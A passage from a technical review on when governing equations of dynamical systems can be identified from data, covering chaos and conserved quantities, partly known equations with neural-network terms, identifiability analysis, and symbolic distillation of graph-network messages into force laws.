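
dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Numerical estimates put the dimension of the Lorenz attractor at about 2.06, just above the required threshold of 2 for d = 3. To prove that the dimension exceeds 2, Shumaylov and colleagues combine two earlier theorems. Moreira and colleagues proved in 2020 that the attractor of an idealised model, the geometric Lorenz flow, has a dimension strictly above 2. Warwick Tucker had already proved, around 2000, that Lorenz's actual equations behave like the idealised model. So one perfect recording determines the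 Lorenz system among all analytic laws. For several other well-known chaotic systems, including Rössler's, the estimated dimensions are also large enough, but nobody has proved the bounds.

These theorems require exact data, which no laboratory can provide. The solutions of an analytic law are analytic functions of time, so a perfect one-second recording determines the rest of the trajectory, and a longer recording adds no information. The theorems also require the fitted function to agree exactly with the law. A network that matches the Lorenz system to within 0.1 per cent on its attractor can still be badly wrong elsewhere, because a difference that is small but not zero on the attractor can be large away from it.

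The earlier guarantee for tanh networks does not fill the gap either. It covers almost any choice of sample points, but points on a trajectory all lie on one curve, and such arrangements may be among the exceptions.

### Why a conserved quantity is an obstacle

The circle example fails because the oscillator conserves x² + y², which is twice its energy, and the same problem arises in much of physics. Suppose a system conserves some analytic quantity G that isn't constant over the whole state space. Along any one trajectory, G keeps its initial value c, so G − c is zero at every visited state but not everywhere. Adding any multiple of G − c to the law therefore leaves the fit unchanged.

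More trajectories don't help either. If G equals c₁, c₂ and c₃ on three recorded trajectories, then (G − c₁)(G − c₂)(G − c₃) is zero on all of them. For the oscillator recorded at radii 1 and 2, one could add (x² + y² − 1)(x² + y² − 4) to either equation without changing the fit. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that when a system has a conserved quantity of this kind, finitely many trajectories can never determine its law among all analytic laws. They also show that building a known conservation law into the search can restore uniqueness.

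Their full condition for analytic laws is slightly more general. A trajectory fails to determine the law if and only if there is an analytic function, not identically zero, that is zero at the start of the trajectory and whose rate of change along it is at most a fixed multiple of the function's size. Such a function stays zero along the whole trajectory. The simplest example is a conserved quantity minus its initial value, because its rate of change is always zero.

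A single planetary orbit may reveal little about the law of force. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, compare gravity, which weakens as 1/r², with a spring-like attraction that grows in proportion to r. On a circular orbit of radius R, the distance never changes, so a spring of the right strength gives exactly the same acceleration. On a slightly elongated orbit, where r stays within a fraction δ of R, the accelerations differ by at most about 3δ. That is 5 per cent for the Earth, but about 30 per cent for Mars, the planet whose orbit Kepler worked out first. The evidence each measurement provides for distinguishing the two laws grows roughly as δ², so one measurement of Mars provides about as much as 30 of the Earth.

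### Does discovery require chaos?

The subtitle of Shumaylov and colleagues' paper is "Discovery Requires Chaos". Taken literally, it's false, and one of the counterexamples is their own. A damped oscillator, with

dx/dt = −y − εx,  dy/dt = x − εy

for a small positive ε, spirals into the origin, and nothing about it is chaotic. Every straight line through the origin crosses the spiral infinitely often, at points that pile up at the origin. An analytic function that vanishes on the spiral therefore vanishes at infinitely many points of each line, piling up at one place, which forces it to be zero along the whole line. Since this holds for every line, the function is zero everywhere, and one trajectory determines the law.

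The second law for the circle, under which trajectories always return to the circle, is discoverable by the same argument. A trajectory that starts at (2, 0) winds in towards the unit circle and crosses each line through the origin infinitely often, at points that approach the circle. This law can therefore be recovered from one trajectory, while no finite number of trajectories is enough to recover the frictionless law.

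But this kind of uniqueness is almost useless in practice. After one lap, the trajectory from (2, 0) is about 0.0000013 from the circle, and each further lap divides that distance by nearly 300,000. The argument depends on infinitely many crossings, but an ordinary instrument would resolve only the first one or two. A chaotic trajectory keeps returning to different parts of its attractor, so it provides new information at a measurable scale.

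Chaos isn't necessary for continuous laws either, since the condition there is transitivity. For example, consider a system of two clock hands that turn at constant speeds whose ratio is irrational, such as √2. Its state is the pair of angles. The hands eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles, so one trajectory is enough to determine a continuous law. The system isn't chaotic, because two copies that start close together always stay the same distance apart.

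Chaos in the usual sense isn't always enough to make a system discoverable either. A frictionless double pendulum is a standard example of chaos, but it isn't discoverable because it conserves energy. Shumaylov and colleagues reply that such a system isn't chaotic in the full space of positions and momenta, because each trajectory is confined to states of one energy. That is consistent with their definition of chaos, which requires a trajectory to reach every part of the space, but it makes their result depend heavily on that definition. They also use a double pendulum to illustrate how informative chaotic motion can be.

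The slogan also depends on having only a few trajectories and a very broad class of possible laws. Someone who can start the oscillator from anywhere and measure its initial rate of change can map the vector field directly. Very little data may be enough if the class of laws is restricted. *Physics from Video* (2026) considers equations of the form z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0, where the observer sees only an unknown smooth function of the position z, extracted from video. Three trajectories that pass through the same positions at three different velocities are enough to recover both coefficients, as well as the position up to a change of scale and origin. Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge that successful methods for non-chaotic systems must search restricted classes or use many more trajectories.

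Their experiments give the slogan more support. They simulated Lorenz-96, a ring of 40 variables driven by a constant force, at 26 force strengths. At each strength they fitted polynomials of degree three or less to a single trajectory and tested the fit at 300 states drawn from a box somewhat larger than the range of the training data. The test error met their 10 per cent threshold only when the force was strong enough to make the system chaotic, at a value of about 4.2.

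They also tried the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving in a galaxy, which conserves energy. The test error never fell below about 90 per cent, however long the trajectory. This failure depended on which functions were allowed as candidates. The true law is quadratic and the energy is cubic, but the candidates went up to degree four, so a wrong law could include the energy. Limiting the candidates to degree two would have removed this particular ambiguity.

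The paper also suggests that chaos helps explain why machine learning has done so well at weather forecasting and less well with engineered systems, which people design not to be chaotic. The paper acknowledges that weather forecasters also have far more data and better prior models. Its experiments can't separate these causes. The Lorenz-96 experiment can't separate chaos from coverage either, because a more strongly driven system also visits a wider range of states.

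### Recovering one set of equations from different kinds of motion

Gallo and colleagues designed their study, published in July 2026, to make that separation. Earlier comparisons had used different systems for different kinds of motion, so a chaotic system might have been easier to recover simply because its equations were shorter. They instead used one system throughout, Lorenz's 1984 model of the atmosphere:

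dx/dt = −y² − z² − 0.25x + 0.25F,
dy/dt = xy − 4xz − y + 1,
dz/dt = 4xy + xz − z.

Changing only the forcing F produced a state that never moves, a small repeating cycle, a large repeating cycle and five degrees of chaos. The recordings omit the start of each run, so they show only the motion that the system settles into.

They tried to recover the equations with two very different programs. SINDy writes each rate of change as a weighted sum of functions from a fixed list, here the 20 polynomial terms of degree three or less, and discards those with small weights. PySR does symbolic regression by evolving a population of formulas. If both programs do poorly on the same recordings, the likely cause is the data.

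The score, called Soft F1, is 1 when a program finds exactly the right terms and coefficients. In an equation with four terms, leaving one out gives 0.87 and halving one coefficient gives 0.84. The table shows scores on noise-free data, first for up to 10,000 samples when the program could also choose wrong terms, and then for 5,000 samples when it could use only the true terms.

| Motion | SINDy | PySR | SINDy, true terms only | PySR, true terms only |
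|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Small cycle | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large cycle | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Chaos | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

The large cycle and chaos both needed about 2,100 samples to reach 0.99, and with fewer samples neither was consistently ahead. When the system was at rest, even a list of the true terms didn't help, because every sample was the same state. The only constraint from that state is that the terms add up to zero, and many choices of coefficients satisfy it.

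Gallo and colleagues also removed all the true terms from the list. The scores then never rose above 0.16, as expected. But on two of the five recordings of the small cycle, SINDy's equations still predicted the held-out rates of change with an R² of 1.00. Both laws were completely wrong, but they passed a standard test of prediction because the test data came from the same cycle as the training data.

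From this evidence, Gallo and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed list of candidate terms, chaos is neither an obstacle nor a requirement. This is logically right, since one cycle that works is enough to refute a requirement, but as practical advice it relies rather heavily on the large cycle of Lorenz-84. When they repeated the analysis on a five-variable version of Lorenz-96, both cycles left some combinations of terms completely undetermined, while every chaotic recording determined them all. On three further systems, SINDy scored between 0.08 and 0.44 on the cycles and about 1.0 on the chaotic recordings. The data need to be varied, and chaos is often a good way to achieve that.

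### Measuring how well the data separate the candidates

Whether a recording is varied enough depends on the candidate terms, and one can check this before fitting. For candidate functions φ₁, …, φₚ, the moment matrix M is the p × p matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the recorded states. If the coefficients of two laws differ by a vector v, the average squared difference between their predicted rates is vᵀMv. The smallest eigenvalue of M is the minimum of vᵀMv over all v of length 1, so it measures how easy it is to detect the change of that size that affects the predicted rates least.

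Take the functions 1, x² and y² on the unit circle. The averages of x² and y² are 1/2, those of x⁴ and y⁴ are 3/8, and that of x²y² is 1/8, so

M = [1, 1/2, 1/2; 1/2, 3/8, 1/8; 1/2, 1/8, 3/8].

Multiplying M by v = (−1, 1, 1) gives zero. The entries of v are the coefficients of x² + y² − 1, so this is the same ambiguity as before. More samples from the circle would estimate the same averages more precisely, but the eigenvalue would stay at zero.

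In Lorenz-84, the smallest eigenvalue was zero at rest, about 0.00006 for the small cycle, 0.0016 for the large cycle and between 0.0017 and 0.005 for the chaotic recordings. The eigenvalue didn't increase steadily with the strength of the chaos, since the most chaotic recordings had almost the same value as the large cycle.

Careful fitting can overcome a small eigenvalue, but not a zero one. SINDy scored 0.64 on the small cycle because of its settings. With no penalty on large coefficients, and a cut-off chosen using knowledge of the true coefficients, it recovered the equations perfectly from about 30 noiseless samples. When Gallo and colleagues added 2 per cent measurement noise, the score fell to 0.60 even with 5,000 samples, and at 5 per cent it fell to 0.28.

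If the eigenvalue is zero, the remedy is to record different states. Gallo and colleagues showed this on a system equivalent to the second law for the circle. With 600 samples from the circle, the ten polynomial terms of degree three or less satisfy three exact identities: x² + y² − 1 = 0 and the same equation multiplied by x and by y. They then replaced half the samples with states from the approach to the circle, starting at various distances from it. All three identities failed on the new data, and both SINDy and PySR recovered the law exactly. Researchers often discard this early part of a recording because the system hasn't settled yet.

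### How much data, and how little noise

The smallest eigenvalue λ also sets a minimum for the number of samples. If the measured rates have independent errors of standard deviation σ, no unbiased method can estimate the least visible combination of coefficients from N samples with a variance below σ²/(Nλ). If σ is 0.1, estimating that combination with a standard deviation of 0.05 requires at least 2,500 samples on the large cycle of Lorenz-84 and about 63,000 on the small cycle. The samples also have to be effectively independent, so measuring the same stretch of motion more often soon stops helping.

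Shumaylov and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for chaotic systems that lose the memory of their past states exponentially fast. Suppose that the true law is a weighted sum of finitely many known functions, and that one fits the weights by least squares to a recording of length T. If the errors are at most δ in the states and δ′ in the rates, and both are small enough, then for a long enough recording the error of the fitted law is, with high probability, at most a constant times

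δ + δ′ + 1/√T.

Recording for four times as long halves the last term but does not change the others. The error is averaged over the states on the attractor. To bound it at other states, one has to multiply by another constant, which depends on the candidate functions and may be large. With infinitely many candidate functions, least squares alone is unstable, and one has to penalise complicated solutions.

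In Gallo and colleagues' experiments, the effect of noise depended on the program as well as on the motion. The team estimated rates from differences between successive noisy states. At 10 per cent noise, SINDy scored 0.30 on the large cycle, 0.55 on the least chaotic recording and 0.44 on the most chaotic one, so chaos seemed to help. With PySR at 20 per cent noise, the most chaotic recording scored 0.25, about the same as the small cycle, while the large cycle and the least chaotic recording both scored about 0.47. Smoothing the data beforehand delayed these failures but didn't prevent them.

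### Linear systems

Linear laws are the most favourable case. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) shows that if two linear systems have coefficient matrices A and Ã, the distance between their sets of solutions, from all starting states up to a given size, is at least c‖A − Ã‖ for some positive constant c. Linear systems with different coefficients therefore always have different sets of solutions.

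The constant is small, though. For two variables, with starting states and coefficients of size at most 1, c ≈ 0.012, so knowing the solutions to within 0.001 guarantees the coefficients only to within about 0.08. The bound also stops improving once the observations last a quarter of a unit of time, so it does not show the benefit of observing for longer, and the true accuracy may be much better.

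This bound compares whole families of solutions, and a single trajectory may contain much less information. In the earlier example, the two quantities decay at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. By Scholl and colleagues' criterion, no single trajectory can then determine the law, even if only linear laws are considered.

If all the coefficients are random draws from a continuous range, such coincidences have probability zero, so researchers often describe linear systems as almost surely identifiable from a single trajectory. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* shows that this is not true when many of the coefficients are exactly zero, as they are in most biological and social networks. Such systems are unidentifiable with positive probability, and current estimation methods also failed on them in the paper's experiments.

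Suppose a system has ten variables, and each of its hundred coefficients is nonzero with probability one in five. About 29 per cent of such systems contain at least two variables that nothing affects, so both stay constant. If the constants are a and b, a third variable driven by the first follows the same trajectory as one driven by a/b times the second. Preferring the simpler formula doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. A second trajectory, in which the two constants have a different ratio, would show which variable is the cause.

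## Equations that are partly known and partly learned

Restricting the class of possible laws can remove ambiguity that better data can't, and researchers usually know enough about a system to do this. For example, an ecologist may know how fast prey breed but not how often predators catch them. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed writing down the known terms of an equation and using a neural network for the rest, which they call a universal differential equation.

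### Fitting a network inside an equation

Their first example is the predator–prey system. The ecologist has many measurements of the prey x and few of the predators y, knows the prey's breeding rate α, and assumes that predators die off at a constant but unknown rate θ. The model is

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y),  dy/dt = −θy + U₂(x, y),

where a neural network supplies U₁ and U₂. Training works as it does for a neural ODE, except that each step adjusts θ along with the network's weights. Afterwards, the ecologist can evaluate U₁ and U₂ at any pair of population sizes and plot them.

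Rackauckas and colleagues recovered both correct terms in this simulation, −βxy and δxy, by fitting formulas to the trained network. The same formula search failed when they applied it to rates of change estimated directly from the data.

Chaotic systems are harder to fit this way, even though their recordings can be the most informative. Nearby trajectories diverge, so even a nearly correct model can have a large loss. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback term during training, K × (measured − simulated), which pulls the simulated trajectory back towards the data. The researchers reduce or remove this term before testing the equations. The method recovered the right functional forms for the Rössler system and for a real electrical circuit, even though the noise in one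 of the circuit's variables was five times as large as the signal.

The feedback makes training easier but doesn't remove any ambiguity. If a model fits noiseless data exactly, the difference in the brackets is always zero, so the feedback term vanishes. Every model that fits exactly without feedback therefore also fits exactly with it.

### A decay rate that no trajectory can determine

Suppose a protein stimulates its own production. If x is the amount of protein, d its decay rate and f(x) its production rate, then

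dx/dt = −dx + f(x).

Let the true values be d = 1 and f(x) = 2x/(1 + x). From any positive starting amount, the protein settles at x = 1, where production and decay are both 1. Now raise d by c = 0.5 and add 0.5x to f:

dx/dt = −1.5x + [2x/(1 + x) + 0.5x].

The extra decay and the extra production cancel, so the whole vector field is unchanged, and so is the trajectory from every starting amount. No further observation of this system can tell the two versions apart. The two laws for the circle, by contrast, differed away from the recorded states, so a new recording could separate them.

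The two versions still describe different biology. Production levels off at 2 in the first and grows without limit in the second. They would also respond differently to changes in the system. If a drug halved the protein's decay rate, x would settle at 3 in the first version and at 7 in the second.

Measuring d separately resolves the ambiguity, because f can be calculated once d is known. If a biologist blocks production and watches the protein disappear, its half-life will be 0.69 units of time if d = 1 and 0.46 if d = 1.5.

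Another remedy is a bound on f together with data at large x. Suppose the biologist knows that production is never negative and never exceeds 2. The alternative f(x) + cx breaks the upper limit once c is greater than 2/(x(1 + x)), and it becomes negative once c is less than −2/(1 + x). Both conditions get tighter as x grows. If production also never falls as x rises, c can't be less than −2/(1 + x)². The values of d that remain possible with perfect data are:

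| Largest x in the data | Production between 0 and 2 | Production also never falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.17 | 0.88 to 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.8 to 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

Because the protein settles at x = 1, the biologist would have to start it at x = 9 to get the last row. The bound alone is of little use if the data never come near it.

The same trade is possible in another of Rackauckas and colleagues' examples, a population that grows and spreads along a line. One network represents growth as a function of the local density. Spreading is a weighted sum of the density at a point and at its two neighbours, and the model learns the weights too. Rackauckas and colleagues report that training recovered the correct weights, which are in the proportion 1, −2, 1. But raising the middle weight and subtracting the same multiple of the density from the growth function leaves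 the model's predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't have determined the −2. Spreading doesn't change a uniform population, so the three weights should add up to zero, and requiring this would remove the ambiguity.

### Parameters and functions, perfect and imperfect data

Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, distinguish parametric identifiability, which concerns the constants in the known terms, such as d, from functional identifiability, which concerns the learned function, such as f. They don't ask whether the network's weights are identifiable, because different weights can compute the same function.

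Each question can be about structural identifiability, meaning whether perfect, unlimited observations would allow only one answer, or practical identifiability, meaning how well the finite, noisy measurements at hand narrow the answer down. In the protein example, neither d nor f is structurally identifiable, and only the combination f(x) − dx is. More of the same data may be enough to fix a practical failure, but a structural failure needs a different experiment or an extra assumption.

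*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, June 2026) shows how to check structural identifiability before collecting any data. It defines a function as structurally identifiable if any two sets of unknown functions and constants that produce the same observations must have that function in common. The method is to eliminate the unobserved variables and see what the remaining equation determines.

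For an example that passes, take two proteins that stimulate each other and decay at the same unknown rate d:

dx/dt = f(y) − dx,  dy/dt = x − dy.

Suppose only y is observed. The second equation gives x = y′ + dy, where y′ is the rate of change of y. Substituting this into the first gives

y″ = −2d y′ − d² y + f(y).

Perfect data show how y″ depends on y and y′. The coefficient of y′ gives d, and f(y) is then whatever remains.

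The example fails if the two proteins decay at different rates, a for x and b for y. The equation becomes

y″ = −(a + b) y′ − ab y + f(y),

and the coefficient of y′ gives only the sum of the rates. In one of Loman and colleagues' simulations a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. Rates of 0.6 and 0.5 have the same sum, but their product is 0.30 instead of 0.24, so adding 0.06y to f gives exactly the same behaviour of y. If neither rate can be negative, the product must lie between 0 and 0.3025, and f is uncertain by anything from −0.24y to +0.0625y.

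Observing x instead of y makes all three unknowns identifiable, provided f is not a straight line, f has no flat stretches, and b isn't zero. Loman and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data from eight starting states. Their 25 best fits agreed on f when fitted to measurements of x but differed widely when fitted to measurements of y. Knowing both starting amounts also makes the unknowns identifiable, because b is then the only unknown in the second equation at time zero.

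These results assume that y and y′ can vary independently, but in a single recording they may not. If y only ever rises during the recording, each value of y occurs with a single value of y′. One can then choose any d and absorb the difference into f(y), even in the example that passes. Separating d from f(y) requires trajectories that go through the same y at different speeds.

The theory also implies that the known terms add nothing in some models. If every equation is the sum of an unknown function of all the variables and a known term with an unknown constant, even perfect data determine only the sums. Loman and colleagues point out that fitting such a model is equivalent to fitting a neural ODE with no known terms.

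The predator equation above has this weakness, since raising θ by c and adding cy to U₂ leaves the equation unchanged. But predation requires prey, so U₂ should be zero when x = 0, which rules out δxy + cy. Loman and colleagues prove that if the interaction terms vanish whenever either species is absent, observing both species determines both interaction functions and both rates. In practice, the recordings also need to include times when prey are scarce. Otherwise U₂ could equal δxy + cy over the recorded range of x and drop to zero only at lower values.

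A single unknown function can be ambiguous even when everything else is known. If f depends on an unobserved variable whose scale is arbitrary, rescaling the variable and the function together changes nothing observable. When two functions are unknown, terms can also move from one to the other without changing the fit, as happened with L and Q on the ring.

### Testing for ambiguity in noisy data

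Loman and Baker studied practical identifiability by simulating models from gene regulation, ecology and epidemiology and adding noise. They fitted each model with different amounts of prior knowledge. In some fits they knew the formula for the function and estimated its constants, while in others they replaced the function with a small network of at most 12 hidden neurons.

They used the profile likelihood for constants. They fixed d at some value, refitted everything else, including the network's weights, and recorded how well the best fit explained the data. They repeated this over a range of values to produce a curve. A flat curve means d could have almost any value, and a sharp peak means the data determine it well. The values where the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

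To test whether the data determine the learned functions, Loman and Baker trained the model from many random starting weights, typically until they had 100 to 200 fits at least as likely as the true model. They then plotted all the learned functions together and calculated the average distance between them. A large spread proves that different functions fit the data. A small spread is weaker evidence that only one function fits, because, as they note, training may have missed others.

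The table gives this spread for three of their models: the self-stimulating protein, the pair of proteins with equal decay rates, and a system of four proteins in which each suppresses production of the next. Numbers can be compared within a row but not between models.

| Model | Observed | Noise | Formula with fitted constants | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protein | The protein | 5% | 0.025 | 4.0 |
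| Two proteins | x only | 10% | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Two proteins | x and y | 10% | 0.0006 | 0.13 |
| Two proteins | x and y | 30% | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| Chain of four | The last one | 15% | 10.4 | 3.7 × 10¹³ |

Observing a second protein helped far more than reducing the noise. With 20 measurements of x alone, the fitted models also predicted y wrongly. In theory, perfect measurements of x would have been enough to recover f, and Loman and Baker did recover it from x alone with 80 measurements and 1 per cent noise.

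The spread across runs is a flawed measure of uncertainty. With the formula known, tripling the noise left the spread at 0.0006, although noisier data must determine the constants less precisely. This is probably because every run found the same best fit, and the spread measures how much the best fits differ, not how far a function could change and still fit the data. The profile likelihood avoids this problem, but it gives intervals only for constants.

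### What the number of networks and their constraints change

Using two networks was less harmful than one might expect. In Loman and Baker's test, a protein X controls both the production of Y and the conversion of Y into Z:

dX/dt = 1 − dX,  dY/dt = R(X) − A(X)Y − dY,  dZ/dt = A(X)Y − dZ.

They observed all three proteins, with 25 per cent noise, and the confidence interval for d stayed narrow even when networks replaced both R and A. This is because the first equation determines d without involving either function. The third then determines A, and the second determines R. The spread of a learned function also didn't grow when a network replaced the other function too.

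The results are less reassuring for a function with a known formula. The spread of R rose from 0.002 to 1.07 when a network replaced A, although Loman and Baker describe the effect on the other function as relatively small. Some of that rise probably comes from the flaw in the measure, since a model containing a network no longer has a single best fit that every run can find.

Constraints made the largest difference in the chain of four proteins. Loman and Baker made a network monotonic by keeping all its weights on one side of zero, and bounded it by rescaling its output to lie between two limits. Requiring the learned function to fall steadily reduced the spread from 3.7 × 10¹³ to 7.4, and adding the bounds reduced it to 0.74. The spread was 10.4 when they knew the formula but not its constants. This comparison favors the network, because they gave it the exact upper and lower limits of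 the true function but didn't give them to the formula.

In a similar test on an oscillating system, the same constraints made the learned functions agree with one another but did not narrow the interval for the decay rate. With the monotonic constraint alone, the functions agreed but were wrong at low concentrations.

### When replacing a formula costs little

Loman and Baker found that a network can sometimes replace a formula with little loss of information about the rest of the model. In the two-protein system, the intervals for d were nearly as narrow with a network as with the correct formula and unknown constants.

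In that model the infection rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of infected people, while the standard textbook model assumes direct proportion. Loman and Baker fitted both versions, and a third with a neural network, to 50 noisy counts of the infected. The textbook model matched the counts closely and gave a narrow interval for the recovery rate, but the interval was centred on the wrong value and the model predicted too large an outbreak. The model with a network gave an interval that agreed with the true value and was barely wider than the one from the correct formula. A narrow interval can therefore be misleading when a model's formula is wrong, and using a network can protect against this.

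The loss of accuracy is not always small. In a model of insects that pass through egg, larval and adult stages, replacing the formula for larval deaths with a network made everything much worse, including the estimate of the egg-laying rate and the prediction of unobserved egg numbers. Loman and Baker had already assumed values for four of the other rates, because the model wasn't structurally identifiable without them. In another run of the two-protein system, y stayed below the point where the true curve starts to level off. Knowing the formula helped because it supplied the part of the curve that the data didn't reach.

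### Choosing a network that the data can support

Most researchers choose the size of a network by how well it predicts. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, published in August 2026, also uses the uncertainty of the weights. The method writes the network as an explicit formula inside the differential equation, so its weights become ordinary parameters like d. It is limited to networks with at least four measurements per parameter and fits each one with a global search, which is less likely than ordinary training to get stuck in a poor solution.

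The next step is to calculate how much each predicted measurement would change if each parameter changed slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix S, and with a diagonal matrix W that weights the measurements by their precision, the Fisher information matrix is

F = SᵀWS.

The inverse of F gives approximate confidence intervals for all the parameters. If F has no inverse, some combination of parameters can be changed slightly without affecting the predictions. The method ranks the candidate networks on four measures: prediction error, a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the width of the widest confidence interval, and the median interval width. It picks the network with the lowest total. An optional last step removes weights that are both small and very uncertain, and refits the rest.

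In one test, a network with ten hidden neurons had half the training error of one with eight. But its widest confidence interval was about 7,000 per cent of the parameter's value, against 881 per cent, so the method chose eight neurons. The researchers compared the chosen networks with conventionally trained ones on four simulated problems:

| Problem | Parameters, conventional | Parameters, new method | Error measured on | Error, conventional | Error, new method |
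|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, nothing known | 1,362 | 32 | New starting state | 12–14% | about 4% |
| Oscillator, one equation known | 881 | 33 | New starting state | 24–26% | under 1.5% |
| Two species, changing interactions | 630 | 14 | One learned interaction | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Epidemic, changing transmission | 34 | 8 | Learned transmission rate | 20% | 0.16% |

The epidemic result is the most relevant to reading laws off networks, because the conventional model fitted the observed infections to within about 1 per cent even though its transmission rate was wrong by 20 per cent.

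It is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from attention to identifiability. The conventional networks used a different training procedure, and the one for the first oscillator still had errors of 7 to 8 per cent on its noiseless training data. Because that network didn't fit the data well, its poor predictions don't show that two functions can both fit well and still disagree. The researchers report that the conventional procedure did much worse on two of the problems even with a network the same size as theirs, and conclude that size alone can't explain the results.

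Their comparison of experiments avoids this confound because they kept the network and the fitting method the same. With 80 measurements of one outbreak, the widest confidence interval for a parameter in the epidemic model was 474 per cent of that parameter's value. With 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks that started differently, the widest was 17 per cent.

Researchers also disagree about whether confidence intervals for weights are worth calculating. Loman and Baker consider them uninformative about the learned function, and they are right that F can lack an inverse merely because the network has a redundant neuron. Narrow intervals can mislead too, because a small network may be unable to represent other functions that fit the data. When Loman and Baker calculated the profile likelihood for the self-stimulating protein, the decay rate appeared to have an upper limit, although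 in theory it has none. They attribute the limit to their network, which was probably too small to produce the steep, nearly straight production curves that higher decay rates require.

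## Fitting formulas to the parts of a trained network

A learned function is only a curve or a table of values, even when the data determine it well. To get a law from it, researchers run symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of the trained component, a procedure called symbolic distillation. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues first tried this on simulated particles in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), and Cranmer and colleagues developed it into a general method in 2020.

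Their results are still the best argument that one can read a law off a network. The networks received the positions, velocities, masses and charges of particles and learned to predict accelerations. The training data contained no forces or formulas. Yet in many of the trained networks, the messages between particles were the forces, apart from a change of axes and scale, and a search program could then find the correct force law.

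### From messages to a formula

The 2020 experiments used simulations of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The simulations covered six kinds of force, including spring and electric forces and attractions that weaken as 1/r or 1/r².

In these graph networks, a message function computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. A node function then computes each particle's acceleration from its own properties and the sum of its messages. Both functions are networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons, and training adjusts them together.

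After training, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the messages for 5,000 pairs of particles and picked the message component that varied most. They gave a search program these values along with the masses, the charges, the displacements Δx and Δy, and the distance r. The program returned the most accurate formula it could find at each level of complexity. Complexity is roughly the number of operators, constants and variables in the formula, with exponentials, logarithms, powers and conditionals counted three times.

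Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so the lowest error can't decide between them. Instead, each formula gets the score

score = ln(E₀/E) / (c − c₀),

where E and c are its error and complexity, and E₀ and c₀ are those of the next simpler formula on the list. The highest score wins. Part of the list for the 1/r attraction in two dimensions is below, with scores calculated from the published errors. Here m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message.

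| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula of complexity 16 is chosen because it cuts the error by a factor of five for two extra units of complexity. Since Δx/r and Δy/r only give a direction, the strength of the interaction is proportional to m₂/r, as it should be. The last step replaces the networks with the formulas and refits the formulas' constants to the original data, which removes errors that built up over two rounds of fitting.

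When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search directly on raw data with six particles, they got a meaningless formula that fitted badly, because there were too many combinations to search. If a law consists of one function inside another, and each has a billion candidates, a direct search has 10¹⁸ combinations to consider, while searching for each function separately leaves two billion candidates in total.

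### Why messages should be forces

There is also a mathematical reason to expect forces in the messages. Fix the state of the receiving particle, and ignore its mass for now. Let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two neighbours, f₁ and f₂ the forces they exert, and φ the node function. If the network's predictions are exact for any number of neighbours, they are exact for one, so φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂. They are also exact for two neighbours, and forces add, so φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. Therefore

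φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

A continuous function with this property for all messages is linear. So φ multiplies the summed message by some matrix M, and Me = f for every neighbour. If messages have as many components as forces, M is square. It also has an inverse, because the forces point in every direction and a square matrix without an inverse couldn't produce them all. So

e = M⁻¹f.

Each message is the true force after a linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch or skew it. That is why the selected formula in the table mixes Δx and Δy.

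In practice the predictions are only nearly exact, and the argument doesn't show how close the messages must be to the forces in that case. The argument also assumes more about the number of neighbours than holds in the experiments. When the number of particles is fixed, a constant can move between the messages and the node function, as it could between the interaction and the self-term on a ring. Cranmer and colleagues allowed for such a constant when they compared their formulas with the true laws.

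If a message has more components than the force, M has no inverse. With 100 components and a two-dimensional force, a message can change in 98 independent directions without affecting the prediction. Its values in those directions can be anything, so the components that vary most may have little to do with the force.

M can also depend on the receiving particle, because the argument keeps that particle's state fixed. The true force in the 1/r simulation is proportional to m₁m₂/r, but the formula in the table contains m₂ but not m₁. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, also found m₁ missing when they repeated the experiment. They explain that the network has to predict acceleration, which is force divided by m₁. The message can be the force, which the node function then divides by m₁, or the acceleration, which the node function passes on. Both give the same predictions.

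In the reported results, the messages for the 1/r and 1/r² interactions are accelerations. One message for charged particles contains q₁q₂ and no mass, so it is a force. The physical meaning of a message therefore differs between systems, and researchers can settle it only by building Newton's second law into the network.

### Equal predictions from different messages

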